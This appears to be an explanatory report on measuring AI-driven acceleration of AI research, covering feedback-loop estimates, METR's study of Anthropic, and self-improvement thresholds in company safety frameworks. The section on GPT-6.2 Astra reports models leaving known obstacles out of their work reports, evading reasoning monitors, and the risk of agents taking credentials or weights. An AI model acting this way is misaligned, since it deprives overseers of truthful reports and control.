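The best reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large models because they expected their models to grow. Companies that double their supply of chips every few months have little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed supply. An AI that had to improve itself on the chips it already had could look for those methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. We can't tell from past data how well it would work, because no leading company has had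 to try it.

### When people still do part of the work

The standard model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do 20% of it at their usual speed, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a one-time fivefold speedup. Once the laboratory reaches that limit, research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again. The loop can sustain itself only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work.

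The fivefold limit assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for any of the human ones. This is often too strict. A team might compensate for mediocre ideas by testing many more of them. Tadepalli gives a more general limit for an automated share α:

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − ε)).

Here ε measures how well one research task can replace another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, ε is 0 and automating 80% of them gives the familiar limit of 5. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 25. The laboratory would need a practically unlimited amount of AI labour to get close to either limit.

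Tadepalli concludes that a self-sustaining loop needs two kinds of progress. Efficiency has to improve, because otherwise the same number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do, also has to improve, because otherwise people slow the loop down. Each kind has its own version of r, which must exceed 1 however high the other is. But AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

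No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli uses the human completion times of METR's test tasks to approximate the mix of short and long tasks in research. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people now did half of the research, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

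The resulting r is 3.45 for capability, well above 1, and 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on which ranges of inputs seemed reasonable. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, holding in 80% of cases. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth.

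The capability estimate is probably too favourable. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that METR's tasks resemble the work in a laboratory. The low success rates of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks give reason to doubt both assumptions. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. If either is a serious bottleneck, the loop would level off even if both values of r were above 1.

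### An estimate for the whole loop

A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They use this test rather than "recursive self-improvement" because people define that phrase in many ways. To answer the question, they follow a gain once around the loop. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms.

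Each of these three steps has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

(algorithms from research) × (research from capability) × (capability from algorithms).

If the product is above 1, progress speeds itself up. The product is k from the series at the start, split into factors that someone could in principle measure.

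For the step from research to algorithms, they use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the step from algorithms to capability, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a rise of about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For the loop to sustain itself, the remaining step, from capability to research, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

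Nobody has measured that step, so they make a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift at all. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

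or 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the uplift over the same period would have had to be roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

On these figures, the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6, so a gain of 1% would grow to somewhat more than 2% once all the feedback had worked through. This would be "ordinary automation with feedback" at its strongest. Progress would be more than twice as fast as with the same people and chips but no feedback, though it would slow down if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

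The 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold gain in an engineer's output produces a smaller gain in research, because much of research consists of experiments that take just as long to run. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model.

The 15% is just as uncertain. It depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth that counts every stage of development. That rate would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The 1.5-fold growth that Gundlach's group found for small models would raise it to over 40%. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from the middle of the range that the loop falls short, but the published data can't rule out either extreme.

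An average over the whole loop can also hide differences between its parts. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making kernels faster. Progress at a laboratory might therefore speed up for a while, then stall once the parts that AI can't improve make up most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Similarly, AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work.

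One METR experiment suggests that current agents run into such limits early. It compared spending on agents with spending on people to speed up NanoGPT training. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements for far less, but largely stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, so another run or a newer model might get further. But if agents quickly use up the easy improvements, running more of them adds little to the feedback loop.

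Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips lead to better models. The calculation leaves out this feedback because it holds the supply of chips fixed. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 could therefore be part of a larger loop that does sustain itself, although building data centres takes much longer than changing code.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the software loop has been getting stronger. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of almost no use to them. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so it would not show a recent increase. If the first eight points had raised uplift to 1.5 and the next eight had raised it from there to 4, each of the later points would have raised it by about 13%, close to the 15% threshold. They do not rule out that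 the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

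## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI development

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on a staff survey because nobody has directly measured how much a better model adds to research. AI companies can easily count the code their models write and track how fast their benchmark scores rise, but the steps in between are harder to observe. Some of the gain is lost at each step, so more code may not give a researcher much uplift (more output than the same person would produce without AI), and more output per researcher may not lead to acceleration (a faster rise in what the models can do).

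### From lines of code to uplift

In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July to work out how much uplift the figure implies. He treats research output Y as a combination of code (C) and everything else a researcher produces (N), such as ideas and experiments:

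Y = C^β × N^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with coding, N stays the same, and eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^β. With β at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is substantially uncertain about it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%.

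The estimate depends much less on how easily code can replace other research work, because a larger coding speedup would apply to a smaller share of researchers' time. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers with fast coding agents will spend most of the time they save on other tasks. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times faster. They would then spend 17% of their time coding, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code replaces other work well, they would spend 83% of their time coding, so coding would need to be only 4.8 times faster to produce the same amount of code, and the uplift would be 2.91.

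Anthropic could find out which of these is closer to the truth by recording how its researchers spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track this, along with the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of staff.

Kwa considers several reasons why the true uplift could be lower. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

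Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa says people at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. He assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but they may write more code simply because it has become more fun. On the other hand, his model includes only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

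Kwa's central guess is an uplift of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His argument makes an uplift well above 1 very likely, but it doesn't establish an uplift above 2, because the estimate depends heavily on β and on the quality of the code.

### What developers believe and what METR measured

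Asking people how much AI helps them avoids these assumptions, but the answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. It decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

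The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. Their error about their own speed is still relevant because most later evidence is self-reported. METR could not simply repeat the experiment with newer tools because, as Kwa explains, developers had become too attached to AI to accept a random ban on it. Their reluctance suggests that AI now helps them, but people can also be reluctant to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

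In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about the value of people's work separately from its speed. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks, most of them minor, works three times as fast but doesn't produce three times as much value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that the value of their work was 1.3 times as high in March 2025 and 2 times as high in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as high by March 2027. METR's trial had found a slowdown during the period that the 2025 estimate covers. The trial involved different people and work, but the contrast is a good reason to discount the later figures too.

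According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported would mean, if taken literally, that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, considers this very unlikely. METR also gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic cited in an earlier risk report, because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way the company framed the questions.

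### From uplift to faster progress

Even a real uplift speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also uses computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood:

research speedup = (uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With the same chips, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This gap between uplift and research speed probably explains why Anthropic wrote in April that its acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling, while Kwa estimated uplift at above 2 a few months later.

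Benchmark scores for a company's models then speed up less than its research does, because part of their growth comes from larger training runs. Genewein and colleagues' growth figures imply that better algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute. If the share is taken as half, finding better algorithms 1.8 times as fast would make capability grow 1.4 times as fast. The table shows the effect of the eightfold increase in code at each step, using the simple formula with β = 1/2.

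| Quantity | Code counted as it is | Code discounted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8× | 4.4× |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8× | 2.1× |
| Speed of research with the same chips | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Rate of capability gain | 1.4× | 1.25× |

These figures for spring 2026 are rough and cover only help with code. But they show how a company could write eight times as much code while its models improved only slightly faster than before.

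### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the rate of improvement directly avoids this chain of assumptions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

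Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It calls this access "unprecedented" in an account quoted by Zvi. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

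METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed, but not all. According to Zvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

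The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. An index of this kind gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It then looks for the values that best explain all the scores together, using a curve such as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a determines how sharply scores rise as models get better. With a at 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One unit higher it scores 73%, two units higher 88%, and three units higher 95%. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty lets researchers compare models even when they didn't all take the same tests.

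METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions built into the scale.

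Those assumptions matter because capability has no natural unit. Recent models have gained more than the index shows if the hardest tasks are spread further apart in difficulty than it assumes, and less if they are closer together. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks, because a small difference in score then implies a large difference in capability. METR notes that models are increasingly close to that point on Anthropic's benchmarks.

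### A steeper line or a single jump

METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Models 2, 3 and 4 in METR's report, which finished training between July and October.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These models are also relevant to Naam's objection that the level of AI capability has risen but its rate of growth has not.

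A one-time jump in an index and a lasting change in its growth rate can look alike for a year. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year. It could rise by 24 points the next year because one unusually good model added an extra 10, or because the growth rate increased to 24 points a year. The two cases differ in the second year, when the index gains 14 points after a jump and 24 after a change in rate.

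Zvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos Preview and little change in the rate of progress before or after it. Models 2 to 4 stayed on the steeper trend line, so METR now considers a lasting change more plausible. This reading is fair, but it relies on three models from one company over about four months, and outsiders cannot test any of them.

### Why METR ruled out training compute

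Anthropic's training runs were getting larger long before October 2025. If compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds about the same number of index points every year, so compute could explain a steeper line only if it had started growing faster.

By a rough calculation, a company would have to multiply its training compute by about seven every year, on top of its usual growth, for compute alone to explain the speedup. On Epoch AI's index, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a rise of about 6.5 points. Going from 14 points a year to 1.9 times that rate would take almost 13 extra points a year, or nearly two more 2.7-fold increases. METR had Anthropic's compute records, and a change that large would be hard to miss in them. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

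If better algorithms supplied all the extra points, and had the same effect as more compute, they would have to provide that whole sevenfold increase. Algorithmic efficiency would then be improving about twentyfold a year, compared with the threefold that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Even the estimate that counts every stage of development gives only tenfold. Either Anthropic has had an extraordinary year, or earlier estimates of algorithmic progress were too low, or the index is overstating the recent gains. METR saw Anthropic's own figures for algorithmic progress, which would help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted them.

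### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is a subjective judgement. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's share of that is 0.72. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

An ordinary way to test this would be to compare Anthropic with a similar company that did not use AI. No such company exists, so METR had to rule out other causes and ask whether AI's help was large enough to explain the change. Both methods leave considerable doubt. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. New training methods could also have contributed, and AI may have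 helped with only some of them.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the faster progress to AI. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's staff were merging about 2.5 times as much code as in earlier years. By the same arithmetic as before, this is an uplift of about 1.6 and a research speedup of about 1.3, which is too small to explain a near-doubling in the rate of progress. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and thinks AI's share grew afterwards. But if progress has been about 1.9 times as fast for the whole year while AI's contribution kept growing, the other causes must have been shrinking at about the same pace. That may have happened, or the rate may have risen during the year, which a single straight-line fit would not show.

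Better evidence comes from what researchers now do with AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Coding agents could plausibly lead to better models this way. This also helps explain why personal productivity can grow much faster than the company's progress, since people usually skipped the experiments they considered least promising.

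In October, staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, up from about 6 times for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People answered by clicking an emoji, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to answer. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true uplift of 12 would make research almost four times as fast, which is well above METR's estimate of the company's overall acceleration. The increase is a little more useful than either number, because the same people may exaggerate by a similar amount each time, but a change in who voted could account for some of the increase.

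### The search for bottlenecks

METR looked for anything that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months, including a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. This finding is directly relevant to the dispute over experiment compute.

However, METR has little confidence in the finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it might have changed again with a few more weeks. A bottleneck can also be hard to see before it takes effect, as code review probably was at Anthropic.

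Zvi treats the absence of bottlenecks as one of the report's main findings and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR itself says only that it sees a significant risk that further progress will lead to faster acceleration, and that it may be missing important bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered seriously or why it changed its mind.

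### Evidence that the public cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they covered. The published case therefore rests mainly on the AECI, which was not the evidence that most persuaded METR.

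Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

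McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a training recipe or a list of promising research directions, but weaker for summary figures. A competitor would learn little from the yearly growth in Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, but outsiders could use it to test whether the acceleration is real. He also gives commercial sensitivity as a reason, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

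METR also disclosed some pressures on its own judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside the company knows whether safety research is speeding up too.

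### How far the result extends

The AECI consists of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or another model can grade. Models may be improving much more slowly at messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Reinforcement learning would tend to produce this gap, because it works best on tasks that a grader can score. Infobae reports that METR considers this one reason its figure may exaggerate the real improvement. In the shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the engineering well but chose poor experiments, which is consistent with slower progress on messier work.

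The comparison period may also have been unusual. Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later growth look faster. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores may have been too low, which would also exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A company that falls behind and then catches up will also show a sharp acceleration, even if the leading models across the industry are improving steadily.

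Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that had little to do with AI doing research. Around the time developers introduced reasoning models, scores on three of four capability measures jumped and then rose two to three times as fast as before, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes. Faster-rising scores therefore don't by themselves show whether people or AI caused the acceleration, since people can speed up progress by inventing a better training method.

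### Weaker signals from other measures

Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's but moved in the same direction. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling, and Zvi gives its estimate as at least 1.5. These statements differ less than they seem to. Much of the argument is about whether the figure is above or below 2, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses that number, but none of the methods is precise enough to settle it.

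OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with a doubling. Its capabilities index has been rising only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's longer-term trend. OpenAI's researchers use agents at least as heavily as most, so heavy use evidently doesn't guarantee a large acceleration. But the companies calculate their indexes differently, and a trend for one company's models is not directly comparable with one for the industry's best models.

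Naam's evidence of slow progress on OpenAI's research tasks is compatible with METR's finding, because Naam's figures cover real work at one company and METR's cover benchmark tasks at another. The same difference within a single company would be strong evidence that the index exaggerates progress on research itself.

Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate could have risen without either of the main companies speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if one company earns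 $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

### What a doubled rate implies about the loop

METR has shown that Anthropic's models are probably improving faster on well-specified tasks, and its case that AI is now the main reason is plausible. Neither finding establishes how strong the feedback loop is. On METR's figures, Anthropic's progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution (1.9 divided by 1.18). If all the feedback had already taken effect, 1/(1 − k) would equal 1.6, where k is the strength of the loop, so k would be about 0.4 and the loop would level off.

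A much stronger loop could produce the same figure today, because each new model takes months to train and the gains from the latest ones have hardly begun to appear. Over time, if the loop levels off, the index's growth would settle at a higher but steady number of points a year, whereas a self-sustaining loop would add more points each half-year than the last, even after allowing for new staff and chips. METR's main estimate can't distinguish the two cases because it fits a single rate to everything since October 2025. Anthropic could do so with the data it already has, by publishing the rate for each half-year alongside its growth in headcount and compute.

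## Self-improvement thresholds in company safety frameworks

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is a reason for extra precautions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar rules. Each company publishes a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and describes what the company will do when a model crosses it. The threshold for self-improvement has to be defined so that employees can check whether they have a good tool or a self-improving loop.

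OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described the loop much as Good had. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the framework warned of a model whose improvements make it better at improving itself, leading to a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to respond to. The later thresholds measure either what AI can do in research (a capability) or how much faster research has become (an effect), and none tests directly for this loop.

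### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's capability levels to two, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical one.

Under the self-improvement category of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. It is met if OpenAI can either build a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or produce a new generation of models, comparable to the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that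 pace for several months. The framework commits OpenAI to halting further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic has changed its threshold more often. In early 2025 it planned to add security measures if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher or speed up scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The 2026 policy covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including AI. Faster AI research serves as an early warning. Anthropic first defined this speedup as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

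Readers took the threshold to mean either that AI capabilities grow twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive, so Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* describes the threshold as overall capabilities improving about twice as fast as they would without a large contribution from AI. This is much harder to reach than doubled productivity. Under Greenblatt's rule, if algorithms supply half of the growth in capability, researchers who are twice as productive improve their models only about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5 would already exceed the productivity version of the threshold.

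Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches acceleration level 1 when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches automation level 1 when it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The cost condition is sensible because an agent that cost twenty times as much as the team it replaced would not let Google do much more research. The revision also extended Google's safety reviews for these levels to large-scale internal use.

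| Level | Condition, in brief | Capability or effect | Questions it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | As much help as a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher | Effect, though OpenAI tests capability | Target |
| OpenAI Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Either | Target, with direction or carry-over |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI automates or dramatically accelerates top research teams | Either | Direction in part |
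| Anthropic, early warning | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Effect | Target and carry-over |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration 1 | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster | Effect | Target and carry-over |
| Google DeepMind, automation 1 | AI could do the work of any team improving AI, at similar cost | Capability | Target and direction |

The levels based on acceleration are relevant to carry-over because they require better AI to be the cause of faster AI progress. None of them tests how strong the carry-over is. A laboratory could work at a steady five times its 2024 pace for a year and still reach OpenAI's Critical level.

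### The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated only Astra as High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. The published evidence is mainly OpenAI's five engineering tests.

None of these tests measures how much more help a researcher has than in 2024, which is what the definition describes. OpenAI's poll comparing its newest internal model with a mid-career engineer comes closer, because its question closely resembles the definition of High. But the poll was small and asked about a hypothetical choice, and OpenAI doesn't present it as the basis for the rating.

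Whether a threshold separates the two models also depends on which measure is used. thezvi notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's capabilities index but differ substantially on several other tests. If OpenAI had relied on the index, it would have had little reason to place them on opposite sides.

OpenAI calls Astra the first model it is deploying externally that meets the High threshold, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. For most dangers, release is the key moment because it gives outsiders access, but a model can help build its successor without being released.

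Along with the rating, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment of models during internal training and evaluation. The system card describes two main dangers. First, a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, for example by altering test results, generating unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but it could weaken safety measures for future models. Second, research agents might get hold of credentials or model weights and use them to operate without authorization.

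Other results in the same system card make these safeguards look less secure. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such omissions mislead researchers, which is one of the dangers OpenAI describes, even if they are only careless. thezvi gives OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra is High, but doesn't expect the safeguards to be enough in a situation where they mattered most.

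Within a week, the High rating also applied to the version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI began offering to paying ChatGPT users in late November, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. The article's examples of what this everyday product does better include comparing hotels for a trip. A High rating therefore describes what a model could do for AI researchers, even if most of its users never ask for such help.

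### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic applies its threshold in long risk reports. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company commits to publishing these reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

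METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and overlooked the danger of a large speedup before full automation. It also counted a missing survey answer as negative, a mistake that matters more in a small sample. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

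METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. The lack of reports is not very strong evidence about AI research, since a company could automate much of it without telling anyone. METR also saw non-public material.

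Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review takes the planned changes into account and still concludes that the report's argument was inadequate.

The next report appeared in August and covers February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds noticeably less conviction in this rating, because models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. Once that happens, a test can no longer show that a model falls short of a threshold. *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic who made the same complaint about one of Anthropic's system cards. All of its research tests were close to saturation, and heavy users reported a median uplift of 2, so the critic saw very little evidence against an imminent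 acceleration. The critic also suspected that the users were exaggerating, which would make the survey unreliable too.

Anthropic therefore had to judge for itself whether its research was moving twice as fast. It concluded that it was not yet, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in its governance, could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's risk report but had not.

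METR reviewed the August report and published its assessment in November. It agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared METR's separate eleven-week study of Anthropic with the company's policy and also thought the threshold had "already been crossed".

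Anthropic's own position changed in the same month. On 2 November, ahead of its planned share sale, it filed an updated prospectus with the US financial regulator. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that it could soon reach the threshold, but maintained that no current model had crossed it. Anthropic also did not expect that it could safely use Claude to develop future frontier models without substantial human oversight.

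Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic made a stronger statement after METR's study came out, saying in its latest filing that it has now crossed its own threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the earlier filing also relied on projections for future models. Anthropic had not announced a response, only that it was evaluating the implications.

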